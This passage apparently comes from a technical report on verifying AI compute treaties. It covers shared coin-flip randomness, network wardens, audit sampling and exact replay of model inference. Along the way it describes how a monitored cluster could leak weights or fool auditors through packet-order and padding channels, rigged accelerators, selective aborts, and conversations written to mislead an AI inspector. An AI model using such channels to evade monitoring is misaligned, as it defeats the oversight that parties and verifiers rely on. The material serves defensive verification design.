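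A function can be hard to reverse and still reveal whether *x* is odd, so Blum's full protocol uses squares instead. Alice sends the remainder of *x*² after division by *n*, the product of two large primes that Bob has chosen. With *n* = 21 and *x* = 2 she sends 4, but 5, 16 and 19 would also have given 4. A simple calculation sorts these four numbers into two pairs, 2 with 19 and 5 with 16, and Bob guesses which pair contains Alice's number. Although he knows the primes, he has only an even chance of being right. To cheat, Alice would have to switch from 2 to 5 after hearing his guess. She would then know both numbers and could factor *n*, because their difference, 3, divides 21. Blum's *n* had 160 digits, and nobody at the time could factor such a number fast enough to cheat this way.

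In Blum's version only Alice learns the result at first. Both parties' devices in the gateway need it, so Cankaya and colleagues use a symmetrical protocol. With 8-bit numbers it works like this:

1. The Prover's device picks 10110100 at random, and the Verifier's device picks 01100111.
2. Each device adds its own name and a long random string to its number, hashes the result and sends the hash to the other. These hashes are the commitments.
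3. When both hashes have arrived, each device reveals its number and random string, and the other recomputes the hash.
4. Both combine the two numbers by XOR, which gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they are the same.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Prover's number | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| Verifier's number | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 |
| Shared result | 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 |

The commitment must be binding, which means that nobody can open it as a different number. Otherwise, a Prover that wanted a result of 00000000 could wait to see the Verifier's number, 01100111, and claim to have picked the same one. The commitment must also hide the number until both sides have committed. Without the long random string, the Verifier could hash all 256 possible numbers to find the Prover's, then choose its own to get the result it wanted. The names stop one device from sending back the other's commitment and later copying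 its opening, which would make the two numbers equal and their XOR always zero.

The result is random as long as one party is honest. For any number the Prover chooses, each of the 256 numbers the Verifier might pick gives a different result, so if the Verifier picks uniformly at random, all 256 results are equally likely. The same holds with the roles reversed. If both parties cheat together, the result may not be random, but then neither is deceiving the other.

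### The party that reveals last

One party has to reveal last, and it can work out the result before the other does. If it dislikes the result, it can claim a fault and stop.

Suppose the party that reveals its number last wants a 1, and the honest party tosses its own coin whenever the protocol breaks down. Half the time the result would be 1, so the last party reveals its number. Otherwise it stops, and the honest party's coin still comes up 1 half the time. This raises the chance of a 1 from 1/2 to 3/4. If the two instead start again after every failure, the last party can keep stopping until the result is 1.

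Better protocols reduce this bias but cannot remove it. Cleve proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) that if at least half the parties may be malicious, they can bias any protocol of *r* rounds by an amount of order 1/*r*, as restated by Beimel, Omri and Orlov in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* (2010). The limit applies to two-party protocols even if only one party cheats, because that party is half the total.

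This is because each party needs a fallback bit in case the other quits. The two fallback bits match only half the time before the first message, but they must always match after the last. The probability of a match therefore has to rise by a half over *r* rounds, so in some round it rises by at least on the order of 1/*r*, and a party that quits at that moment can use the difference to bias the result. No cryptographic assumption helps, since the cheater only has to follow the protocol and choose when to stop. Reducing the bias to about one in a thousand would take on the order of a thousand rounds.

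In Blum's protocol, Alice and Bob sign their messages. If one of them stops because the toss went badly, the other can take the signed messages to a judge, who can force completion. Rival states have no judge who could do this, but the gateway has other protections.

The other side can see an abort. Two machines in the same building should rarely fail to finish an exchange, so the parties can count such failures against the fault budget, which limits a covert adversary to a few aborts.

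Cankaya and colleagues also have the devices prepare numbers in bulk before the packets arrive, and have the warden take them strictly in order. If the devices tossed coins for each connection separately, a cheating device would need one abort on average for every bit it wanted to set. With a large batch, it has to accept or reject all the numbers together. If one batch serves an hour of connections and the device can abort three times without penalty, it can choose among four batches, which lets it send two bits in that hour. The fixed order prevents it from saving a useful number for later.

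Stockpiling random numbers also keeps the data centre running during a dispute. Without a stockpile, the Prover could be unable to open new connections if the Verifier's device stopped taking part in coin tosses. Each connection uses two random bytes for a port and four for a sequence number, so 1,000 connections a second use about 520 megabytes a day, and several days' supply is easy to store.

### Who knows the numbers in advance

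The protocol prevents either party from choosing the numbers, but both devices have them before the warden uses them. Cankaya notes that predicting the numbers would let a Verifier break into the Prover's TCP sessions, or let a Prover communicate secretly with its cluster.

Suppose the Prover's cluster wants to send a 0 to an accomplice outside, and it knows that the next number in the buffer is odd and the one after it is even. It can open a throwaway connection to use up the odd number, then open a real one. The accomplice reads the real connection's even port number as a 0. Using the numbers in strict order does not prevent this, because the cluster decides when to open connections.

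The random numbers therefore have to stay inside the gateway. The Prover's coin-flip device must have no link to the Prover's cluster or staff, which inspectors can check by following the cables. The Verifier's device must have no way to send its owner the upcoming numbers. Its only outgoing connection is the link that carries the hashes, and the Prover checks every bit sent over it.

Shortening the time between revealing a number and using it would also help. The devices could commit to a day's supply of numbers and reveal each one only when a connection needs it. Each reveal would take microseconds between neighbouring machines. But the last device to reveal could then abort selectively, based on which connection the number was for. Revealing small batches a few seconds ahead looks like a reasonable compromise, though it would need testing.

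If the cluster encrypts its internal links, a Prover who chose the keys freely could hide messages in them, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest that coin flips could also supply the keys. Under the symmetrical protocol, however, the Verifier's device would know every key and could read the traffic. Blum's one-sided version seems to fit better. The Prover would commit to a number, the Verifier would openly reply with its own, and the Prover would use the XOR of the two as the key. The Prover would open its commitment only in the auditing environment, so the key would be random and the Verifier would not know it.

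### Rewriting the headers

An active warden is a device that rewrites passing traffic so that it cannot carry hidden messages. In Simmons's story of the two prisoners, the warden reads their letters. An active warden would also retype them, in case the handwriting carried a code.

Many fields are easy to clean because they need no particular value. The warden sets padding and reserved bits to zero. Ports and sequence numbers take more work, because both ends of the connection rely on them.

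Suppose a customer's request arrives from port 5000 with the initial sequence number 1,000. The warden takes the next two numbers from the buffer, say 43,817 and 7,300, writes them into the packet, and records the change in a table. The server receives a request from port 43,817 and replies to that port. The warden checks that the reply comes from the port the customer addressed, because the server could otherwise signal through its choice of port. It then changes the reply's destination port from 43,817 back to 5000. For the rest of the connection, the warden adds 6,300 to the sequence number of every incoming packet and subtracts 6,300 from every outgoing acknowledgement. The server also picks an initial sequence number, which the warden shifts in the same way.

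Cankaya and colleagues use one table for connections that outsiders open and another for those that the cluster opens, because a different party could cheat with the source port in each case. Each TCP connection needs about 200 bytes of memory.

If many connections run between the same two machines, the next random port may already be in use. With 28,232 ports, the chance of at least one clash reaches one half at about 200 connections. The warden needs a fixed rule for handling clashes, such as taking the next number in the buffer, and both parties must be able to check that it followed the rule.

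They can check this because their coin-flip devices hold the same list of numbers and receive the warden's output through splitters. In the enhanced version that Cankaya describes, the devices also receive the warden's input. Each device can then compute what every header should contain, so it no longer matters who built the warden. As with the hashes, this detects cheating but doesn't prevent it, and a rigged warden could leak one packet's worth of secrets before anyone noticed.

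### What NetWarden achieved

*NetWarden* (2020) provides the best evidence that a warden can keep up with a fast network. Xing, Kang and Chen built the warden at Rice University from a programmable switch. A switch forwards packets between machines, and the owner of a programmable one can also make its chip inspect and change each header. The chip rewrote headers and measured the gaps between packets. An ordinary server beside the switch handled jobs too complex for the chip, such as storing packets and releasing them later.

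In tests of NetWarden, an attacker who controlled a server tried to leak a 2,048-bit encryption key. The table shows what the attacker could hide in several header fields and how NetWarden responded.

| Field | Hidden capacity | Defence | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet identification number | 16 bits a packet | Replace with a random number | Nothing |
| Initial sequence number | 32 bits a connection | Replace, then shift all later numbers | Nothing |
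| Acknowledgement number | 11 bits a packet | Hold partial acknowledgements until the full one is due | Nothing |
| Receive window (how much more data the sender can accept) | 16 bits a packet | Clear the last digits | 2 bits a packet |

The switch still carried 99.98 gigabits a second on each 100-gigabit port, and the defences added 3 to 101 nanoseconds of delay. The switch could track 200,000 connections at once, the most that would fit on the chip.

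These results were excellent for protecting one key, but the two bits left in the receive window would be a serious leak in an AI data centre. The 100,000-chip cluster in Cankaya and colleagues' storage estimate sends up to 200 million packets a second. At that rate, two bits per packet add up to 50 megabytes a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under six hours. The warden could instead write the same window into every outgoing packet and store any excess data that arrives. This should add little overhead when a cluster mostly receives short prompts.

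NetWarden could also run out of capacity. Its table holds 200,000 connections, which Cankaya and colleagues consider ample because they expect only about a thousand at a time. But a gateway might serve 5,000 chips that together produce 10 million tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second per user, the chips would be producing 200,000 answers at once, which would fill the table if each answer had its own connection. If each answer lasted ten seconds, 20,000 new connections would open every second, while NetWarden could handle only 1,200. The estimate of a thousand therefore assumes that the Prover's equipment sends many answers through each long-lived internal connection. This is a common arrangement, but a treaty would have to require it.

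Xing and colleagues assumed that everyone could trust the warden, which was reasonable because they were defending a network's owner against intruders. According to Cankaya, every existing warden relies on trust in whoever made and operates it. The gateway design adds the shared random numbers and the observing devices, so far only in simulation.

### Packets on a timetable

Even with clean headers, the cluster can signal through the timing of its packets, for example by leaving a short gap for 0 and a long gap for 1. Cankaya cites a calculated maximum of about 82 kilobits per second for such a channel on a one-gigabit-per-second link.

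NetWarden delayed only the connections that had suspicious gaps between packets. Without a defence, the attacker's accomplice read over 80 per cent of the bits correctly once the changes in timing exceeded 20 microseconds, but with NetWarden the accomplice did no better than guessing. Delaying the packets slowed a long transfer by a quarter, but NetWarden recovered nearly all of the lost speed by acknowledging packets early, which makes TCP send faster. The server that stored the packets could handle only 4.5 gigabits a second of suspicious traffic.

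Looking for covert channels before deciding which traffic to clean is a poor fit for a treaty. NetWarden judged the gaps between packets by comparing them with normal traffic recorded by the network's administrator, who under a treaty would work for the suspect. Detection is also less reliable than one set of tests suggests. *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts* (Li and Song, 2026) found that existing detectors were not robust across different applications and had problems that included many false alarms.

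The gateway therefore re-times all user traffic, which is separate from the Prover's re-timing of the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues have the warden store packets for a fixed window, for example 10 milliseconds, then send them back to back at full speed. This removes the gaps within a window, but the number of packets can still carry a message. At 100 gigabits a second, a 10-millisecond window holds 125 megabytes, or 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. By choosing how many packets to send, the cluster can convey about 19 bits (log₂ 625,000) per window. At 100 windows a second, that is roughly 20 megabytes a day.

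The order of the packets can carry far more information. Three packets from three different connections can leave in six orders, so the choice of order can encode 2.6 bits. If a full window holds equal numbers of packets from just two connections, the cluster can convey almost one bit per packet by deciding which connection goes next. At about 625,000 bits a window, or 7.8 megabytes a second, it could send out a one-terabyte model in a day and a half. More connections would allow more orders. The plan in Cankaya's earlier account, to release packets in their original order, would do nothing to close this channel.

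As a remedy, Cankaya and colleagues propose a timetable. Every connection gets a fixed number of packets in each window, and the connections always take turns in an order the warden assigns.

A packet that arrives at a random moment waits 5 milliseconds on average for its window to close. Users would hardly notice this delay, since a model takes about 30 milliseconds to produce each token. The lost bandwidth is a bigger problem. If a connection has one slot every 10 milliseconds and a new token every 30, two of every three slots carry padding. Large files need a separate schedule, because loading a one-terabyte model at 1,500 bytes every 10 milliseconds would take 77 days.

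Padding may also reopen the channel. Systems that disguise timing, such as *NetShaper* (2024), let their operators trade privacy against bandwidth and delay, and usually protect a connection from an eavesdropper who cannot tell encrypted padding from data. Under a treaty, the recipient may be the cheater's accomplice, who can see exactly which slots held only padding. A cluster could then send the accomplice about one bit per token by delivering some tokens one slot late, or up to 25 megabytes a second in total. Cankaya and colleagues expect a fixed timetable to leave only the opening and closing of connections as a signal, but that seems to require every slot to carry data until the answer ends.

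The warden could come close to this by holding back the first second of each answer and then releasing tokens at a steady pace. A token that came half a second late would still leave on time. Any remaining gaps would be rare enough to count as faults. Users would wait a second longer for the first word, a noticeable delay for a chatbot.

The cluster could still send hidden data by choosing when connections open and close. If it could end each of 1,000 connections a second in any one of 100 time windows, it could send 6.6 bits per connection, or about 70 megabytes a day. Using long-lived connections that open and close only at agreed times would remove most of this capacity.

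### Who draws the audit sample

Audits also depend on a random choice of which hashes the Prover must explain. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the Verifier makes this choice and can do so as often as it likes.

To catch false records, the Verifier can draw the sample with its own random number generator, which the Prover does not need to trust. The Prover must not be able to predict the sample while it can still change its records, and the hashes fix those records before the Verifier chooses.

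However, the Verifier does not have to choose records at random. In Cankaya's working paper, the Verifier issues random challenges but can also use the Prover's manifest to target particular types of record. A hostile Verifier could repeatedly request records from the hours when a military customer was probably using the cluster. The auditing environment should release only a verdict, but these requests would bring the Prover's most valuable records into a room with the Verifier's machines, where any small leak would do the most harm. The Verifier could also use its choice of records to send instructions to those machines. Picking one record out of a million conveys about 20 bits, so 3,200 requests could convey 8 kilobytes.

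Both abuses would be prevented if the two parties produced a random number together and used it to select the records, because neither could then influence the choice. Cankaya and colleagues do not propose this, but it follows naturally from the coin-flip protocol.

The abort problem is most serious here, because a Prover who saw that the sample included a false record would have a strong reason to claim a fault. The parties can prevent this by having the Verifier commit to its number first, the Prover then send its own number openly, and the Verifier reveal last. The Prover then never sees the sample before it is final. If the Prover sends nothing, the parties can treat its number as zero, and the draw is still fair because the Verifier committed to its own number beforehand. Only the Verifier can stop after seeing the result, and the rules can make it forfeit that audit if it does.

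A purely random draw would also stop the Verifier from following up a tip from a whistleblower. To keep some flexibility, the parties could draw at random within a category, such as all records labelled as answers from a certain week, and let the Verifier make a few requests for specific records each year.

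## Recomputing sampled work on separately trusted machines

Once a hash has been drawn, someone has to open the corresponding record and check the work. The record contains a customer's conversation, and rerunning it requires the model's weights, so this step brings the Verifier's machines closer to the Prover's secrets than any other in the system. Cankaya therefore puts the auditing environment inside the Prover's data centre, so that no record has to leave the building, even encrypted.

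### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the draw picks a hash that the tap sent out one afternoon in March. In Cankaya's working paper, the audit goes as follows:

1. The Verifier sends the hash into the auditing environment over a one-way fibre.
2. The Prover supplies the preimage, its manifest entry, and the settings under which the original job ran. In this case the manifest labels the bytes as an answer from an approved model.
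3. Each party's computer hashes the preimage and compares the result with the March hash. It then reassembles the packets into a conversation and checks that the label is true.
4. Each computer loads the declared model and runs it again on the customer's question, to see whether it produces the recorded answer.
5. Each computer screens the job against the agreement. Was the model on the approved list, and did the customer use it for anything forbidden?
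6. The computers compare their verdicts.
7. If the verdicts match, the result leaves through the Prover's gateway, and both parties receive a copy.

If nothing is wrong, the result may contain only the hash that the Verifier asked about. If the job broke a rule, the result can point to the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data itself.

The manifest that enters the room is more detailed than the one the Verifier sees outside. It can list the exact tokens and include a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

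A finding that a customer committed fraud means that the audit has worked. The audit itself can fail in three ways:

| What happens | What it implies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The preimage is missing, or it gives a different hash | The Prover has lost or altered the record | The Prover fails the challenge outright |
| The replay gives a different output | The declared settings were false, the job was not what the Prover claimed, or something malfunctioned | An investigation |
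| The computers reach different verdicts | At least one of them is faulty or rigged | Nothing leaves the room, and an investigation begins |

Without the rule about missing records, a cheater could deliberately delete the records that would expose it. The rule is harsh, since disks do fail, but an honest Prover can protect itself by storing copies.

### How many records to open

The formula for random sampling follows from the chance that every check misses. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, a randomly chosen record is genuine with probability 1 − *p*. If the Verifier opens *n* records, each chosen independently, all of them are genuine with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of opening at least one false record is therefore

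1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, because the probability that none finds one is 0.999^3,200, or about 4 per cent.

The Verifier can also use the formula backwards, to ask how much cheating could have escaped an audit that found nothing. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*. For 300 clean checks, *p* is 0.99 per cent. If that share of the records or more had been false, at least 95 out of 100 such audits would have found one. Cankaya gives these values:

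| Checks | Share of false records that a clean audit rules out (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.995% |

The size of the cluster does not affect the chance of finding a false record, because every draw has the same chance *p* of hitting one, unless the sample is a large part of the whole. If the Verifier opens 3,200 of 10,000 records, ten of which are false, the chance of finding at least one is 98 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the same size of sample from a much larger cluster with the same share of false records.

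However, the formula limits only the share of false records, and a small share of a large cluster's work can still be a lot. Cankaya's example is a site with 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If one request in a million were forbidden, the site would produce 17,000 forbidden answers a day, and 3,200 checks a day would miss all of them on 99.7 per cent of days. Over a year of daily audits, though, the chance of at least one detection is 69 per cent.

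The formula assumes that the draw is random, that the Prover cannot predict it, and that a check always exposes a false record. If each check independently exposes a false record only half the time, *p* is effectively halved, and 3,200 checks have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 0.1 per cent share of false records. If the Prover can fool every check, running more of them does not improve the chance of detection.

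Some records also take far more computing than others, so one false record in a thousand may account for more than a thousandth of the work. Cankaya suggests checking smaller units, such as single passes through the model, instead of whole conversations.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, estimates that three large server processors could do the arithmetic for 3,200 checks in a day, assuming 6,000 tokens per request and a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Copying the exact behaviour of an AI chip would take at least ten times as many processors. Checking 32,000 samples of 100,000 tokens each would need about 275 processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least 2,750 to copy the chip's exact behaviour. The latter figure exceeds the "tens to hundreds" given in the paper but is still small compared with the 200,000 AI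 chips at a large site.

### Three computers that must agree

Cankaya recommends at least three computers in the auditing environment, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. They should come from different supply chains and run different software. Each is a small cluster, and the whole environment might fill only three server racks. Splitters deliver the same input to all three computers and let them compare every output before it leaves. No customer is waiting for the results, so the computers can be slow.

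If the Verifier's computer includes part of the model's weights in its output, that output will not match the others and will stay in the room. Similarly, the Prover's computer cannot clear a forbidden job by itself.

However, requiring the computers to agree gives each party a veto. If the Prover's computer reports that a forbidden job was harmless, the computers release no verdict, and the Verifier learns only that they disagreed. A guilty Prover would prefer this to a finding against it, so the treaty has to penalize unexplained disagreements. As with the tap, a third machine helps investigators decide where to start, though it helps less if the third party is an ally of either side.

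Other systems also withhold an output until a second calculation has confirmed it. Cankaya describes three that researchers designed with security in mind:

- N-Variant Systems runs several versions of the same program and releases nothing until their results agree. An attacker needs a single input that defeats every version at once. The versions differ in software, and the project did not address differences in hardware.
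- SAFER PATH uses a small trusted unit to manage a program that runs on many untrusted commercial processors, any of which may contain a trojan. Its security depends on processors of different designs, but the prototype had 30 identical cores on one FPGA.
- TrustGuard puts a simple chip, called a sentry, between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic and blocks any output that does not check out. Researchers tested it in simulation and built a prototype from 3,543 lines of hardware code, which is short enough for formal verification.

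TrustGuard is good evidence that a small device can control what a complex one sends out. But it relies on a single sentry that everyone trusts, and rival states have no such device. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft also compare redundant computers, but mainly to survive faults rather than resist attacks. None of these precedents tested the conditions a treaty would face, in which hostile suppliers build the machines and each tries to defeat the others.

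Redundancy works only if the computers have different flaws. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of finding a usable flaw in each of three computers. If the flaws are unrelated, the attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of defeating all three, but if the computers share the same vulnerable program, the chance is one in ten.

Computers from separate suppliers can still share flaws. All three have to read the same packet formats, run the same model and apply the same rules, so their engineers will be tempted to reuse code. The screening step looks especially weak. Cankaya expects AI inspectors to judge whether a conversation broke the rules, and an accomplice could write one with instructions that mislead the inspector. The same text could mislead all three computers if they run the same inspector, but different inspectors will sometimes disagree about honest records.

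### A small controller and a fast accelerator

Rerunning a large model quickly requires AI accelerators, which are too complex for even one state to secure fully. Cankaya therefore divides each party's computer into two parts. A small controller that its owner can trust, perhaps an FPGA, does the security-critical work. The other part, the accelerator, can be an ordinary AI chip that nobody trusts.

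The controller gives the accelerator the job's inputs but not the recorded output, then compares the accelerator's result with that output. Withholding the output means a rigged accelerator has to do the calculation. Otherwise, it could return a copy of the recorded output, even if the declared model would never have produced it.

This prevents simple copying, but a chip rigged by the Prover's allies may get the answer in other ways. One is through the job's settings, which the Prover supplies at the audit, when it already knows the false output. AI chips process requests in batches, and if the Prover supplies a whole batch, it could hide the false output in another customer's text. The controller could prevent this by accepting only the batch size and filling the other places with dummy text. In Cankaya's experiments, the contents of the other requests did not affect the result.

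The fastest replay method gives the accelerator the question and the recorded answer together, and has it calculate how strongly the model favoured each token. This creates another way to cheat, because a rigged accelerator could return numbers that favour the recorded tokens. In Cankaya's example, the accelerator also receives the tokens, but the controller withholds the activations that the Prover logged and uses them for the comparison.

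Withholding the logged activations from the accelerator still fails if the accelerator can recognise the job. The Prover could use a secret formula to compute false activations from the question and answer, then log them. An accelerator built to apply the same formula when it finds a certain pattern in the question would produce matching activations without having received the logged ones. This is harder if the controller also withholds the answer and has the accelerator generate it from the question, because the accelerator would probably have to contain the forbidden model to produce the text of that model's answer.

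The Verifier can also repeat some audited jobs on slow processors that it trusts. If it suspects every accelerator, only these repeated jobs count toward *n* in the sampling formula. The estimate of about 30 server processors for 3,200 checks suggests that a state could run the checks without any accelerators, if an ordinary processor can reproduce an AI chip's results exactly.

### Why the same calculation can give different bits

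Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

An AI chip adds up thousands of products for each number it computes. It splits the sum among many small units, and the way the software splits it depends partly on the batch size. The answer to a question can therefore depend on how many other customers asked something at the same moment. A tiny difference in a sum may change which of two words the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered the same question 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely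 next word, and produced 80 different answers.

Cankaya's replay paper distinguishes two causes of differing results that look alike from outside. Usually the software fixes the order of the additions, so anyone who knows the conditions can repeat it. But some programs use atomic additions, in which each unit adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes. The order then depends on small timing differences, and nobody can repeat it reliably.

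In tests of models from several companies, Cankaya found atomic additions only in certain programs for models with heavily compressed weights. One model gave varying results with such a program and identical results after a switch to another. For everything else, the Prover has to log:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the compressed form that the chips used
- how it divided the AI model among chips
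- the versions of all software
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes one integer per step. The Prover must also log the random seed and settings it used to choose each token.

### Reproducing a chip's rounding errors

With these conditions fixed, repeated runs in Cankaya's tests were identical to the last bit. Two A100 chips (an Nvidia AI chip from 2020) rented from different companies also gave matching results. Results differed between most chip designs, though those from the H100 and the newer H200 matched. One minor software update did not change the results, while an older major one shifted the model's internal numbers by 1 to 5 per cent.

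Cankaya then wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts an Nvidia chip's results. The program adds numbers in the same order as the chip and cuts off digits at the same point. For functions that the chip only approximates, such as exponentials, Cankaya recorded the chip's output for every possible input, which took a 4-gigabyte table for one function. A separate catalogue lists which calculation method Nvidia's software uses for each size of problem.

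The tests used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, which alternates between two types of block:

| What Cankaya compared | Numbers that differed |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward blocks on four types of Nvidia chip | None |
| An attention block on an A100, 4,000 tokens | None of about 71 million |
| The full model on an A100 | None |
| Feed-forward block on an H100, 100 tokens, with Nvidia's standard library | 37.9% at one stage |

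The exception came from a calculation method that Nvidia keeps secret, and it did not occur with longer texts. These results make exact replay on unrelated hardware plausible. However, leading models are far larger, and most use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model for each token. Cankaya expects the method to extend to them because they use the same basic operations. The emulator does not cover training, where atomic additions are more common. The published comparisons seem to have been run on whole texts at once, which is how a model processes a prompt, so token-by-token generation needs separate tests.

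Exact replay could expose work that the Prover left out of its records. If the Prover added a secret request to a batch, the larger batch could change the rounding of the declared answers. An approximate comparison would miss this change. When Cankaya replayed jobs on a different type of chip without emulation, batch size affected the results no more than the ordinary difference between the chips did. Even exact replay can miss an added request. With prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, every batch size gave the same result, and during generation some neighbouring sizes did too.

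Machines from separate supply chains may not reproduce each other's results exactly. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) compared x86 and ARM, the two main families of general-purpose processor, on models that turn text into lists of numbers. With the same software, their results differed by about two ten-millionths, which is harmless in ordinary use but enough to make their hashes differ. Results in an 8-bit format shifted by much more, up to 0.03 depending on what else was in the batch, because the format scales its numbers to fit the whole batch. Logging the batch size would therefore not be enough to replay work in that format, and filling the batch with dummy text would change the results.

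The Prover could avoid logging batch sizes by using batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20 per cent for a version that Thinking Machines Lab published in 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, claims minimal overhead for the software behind its 2026 V4 model. If DeepSeek's claim holds up elsewhere, slowdown is no longer a serious objection to deterministic inference. But batch-invariant software would also remove the trace that a secret request leaves in the rounding.

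### Accepting small differences

Karvonen and colleagues instead allow for rounding differences. Their method, DiFR (divergence from reference), relies on how a language model's next token is chosen. The model gives each possible token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the Verifier replays the job with the same random seed, the noise is identical, so an honest result can differ only because of rounding.

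In their tests, the replay picked the same token over 98 per cent of the time. When it picks a different one, DiFR measures the gap between the two totals:

gap = (total of the token that the replay picked) − (total of the token that the Prover reported).

If the replay gives "dog" a score of 5.02 and the reported token "cat" a score of 5.00, rounding could explain the gap of 0.02, but it could not explain a gap of 3. The Verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

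The team tested three models with up to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model. Within 300 tokens, DiFR detected almost perfectly when a provider had secretly compressed a model's weights to 4 bits to save money. Detecting subtler compression of the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second version, which compares compressed activations, detected the 4-bit weights from two tokens, but it cannot check how the provider chose the tokens. A cheating provider could write any text, run the approved model over it and log valid activations.

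When DiFR compares only tokens, the Prover's only extra work is recording the seed. Replay can run three to five times faster than the original job because the Verifier feeds in the whole text at once. DiFR is weaker when the machines differ. With the largest of the three models and a mixture of chip types, its standard score could not reliably detect a small change in the randomness setting, though it could on matching hardware. The Verifier also needs a trusted set of honest runs to decide how large a gap is normal. A Prover who helped produce that set would have a reason to make its honest runs as noisy as possible.

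Karvonen and colleagues report detection at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. If a treaty applied that rate to each record, 3,200 checks a day would produce about 32 false alarms. DiFR is therefore better suited to finding persistent cheating across many records than to judging one short conversation. The tolerance also leaves the Prover some room to hide messages in the choice of tokens.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

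If the computers in the auditing environment still get different results, the parties need to find out which one is wrong. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for customers who rent computing from strangers. The customer gives the same job to two or more providers. If their results differ, a referee with very little computing power finds the error.

For a training run, the providers save checkpoints and send the referee their hashes. Suppose the hashes match up to checkpoint 7 and differ at checkpoint 8. Both providers rerun that stretch with more frequent checkpoints, and repeat this until they find the first training step where their results differ. They then hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation with the same inputs but different outputs and runs that operation itself. With 20 checkpoints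 in each round, the providers rerun less than 6 per cent of the training.

Verde guarantees the right result if at least one provider is honest. If all of them return the same false result, the referee has no dispute to resolve. The shared flaws that could defeat an audit by three computers would therefore defeat Verde as well.

The method also requires honest machines to produce exactly the same results, so Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a software library that adds numbers in the same order on all supported hardware. With RepOps, large matrix multiplications took less than 30 per cent longer than with standard software, and running or training a billion-parameter language model on an A100 took about 60 per cent longer. Running a whole data centre this way would be expensive for a Prover.

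The auditing environment might not need RepOps. If Cankaya's emulator makes all three computers add numbers in the Prover's original order, they could use Verde's procedure whenever they disagree. Each party's controller might then be powerful enough to calculate the disputed operation itself. Nobody has tested this combination.

### Deciding what a mismatch means

Verde can identify a faulty computer in the room, but the problem is harder when all three agree with each other and none reproduces the Prover's recorded output. Further replays can rule out some explanations:

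| Cause | What investigators would probably find |
|---|---|
| A bit flip in an auditing computer | The mismatch disappears when they repeat the job |
| A bit flip in the original run | The mismatch remains, usually in a single record |
| A wrong software version in the log | Many records from the same period fail, and the correct version fixes them |
| Cheating | The mismatch remains, and the cheater may have made it resemble an accident |

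A large site has many real faults that a cheater could imitate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's published training records that 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. That estimate covers failures that interrupted the work, but designing a treaty would require knowing how often errors silently change an output.

Allowing for honest faults makes sampling less likely to catch cheating quickly. Suppose honest faults cause one mismatch in 10,000 checks. With 3,200 checks a day, one would occur about every three days, so the parties could not treat each mismatch as a violation. If they investigated only when a day had three or more, honest faults would trigger an investigation about three times in two years. But the chance of catching a Prover that falsified one record in a thousand would fall from 96 to 68 per cent on any one day. Over three days of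 cheating, it would be about 97 per cent.

Cankaya has not worked out the agreed steps for disclosing more after a mismatch, but replay methods suggest a possible order. The computers could first repeat the job, then run it on the type of chip the Prover used. If the mismatch remained, the parties could open more records from the same machine and hour. Finally, the Prover might let a third party's experts examine the record and the original hardware. Each step would reveal more of the Prover's secrets, so an honest Prover would also have a reason to keep accurate logs.

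Tests cannot decide what the parties should do if the cause of a mismatch remains unclear. Cankaya calls the meaning of "investigation" partly political and leaves it outside the working paper. A government that wants to leave the treaty could call any bit flip cheating. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. The parties would have to decide how many unexplained mismatches count as a violation and who makes that finding. Settling both before the first audit would prevent either side from choosing the standard to suit the result.

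## Checking work without showing it to the Verifier's machine

In the audits described so far, the Verifier's computer reads the Prover's weights and its customers' conversations. The Prover relies on the sealed room, and on the comparison with the other computers, to keep this data from leaking. No room is perfectly sealed, so suppose that shielding limits all hidden leaks to a total of one kilobit a second. At that rate, a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters (8 × 10¹² bits) would take about 250 years to leak, or 16 years if a thief compressed it sixteenfold. But a page of notes on an unpublished training method, about 2,000 characters, would leak in 16 seconds.

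A limit on bandwidth therefore protects weights well but does little to protect short secrets. A Prover with valuable short secrets would rather not show the records to the Verifier's machine at all.

### Who owns the machine and who owns the room

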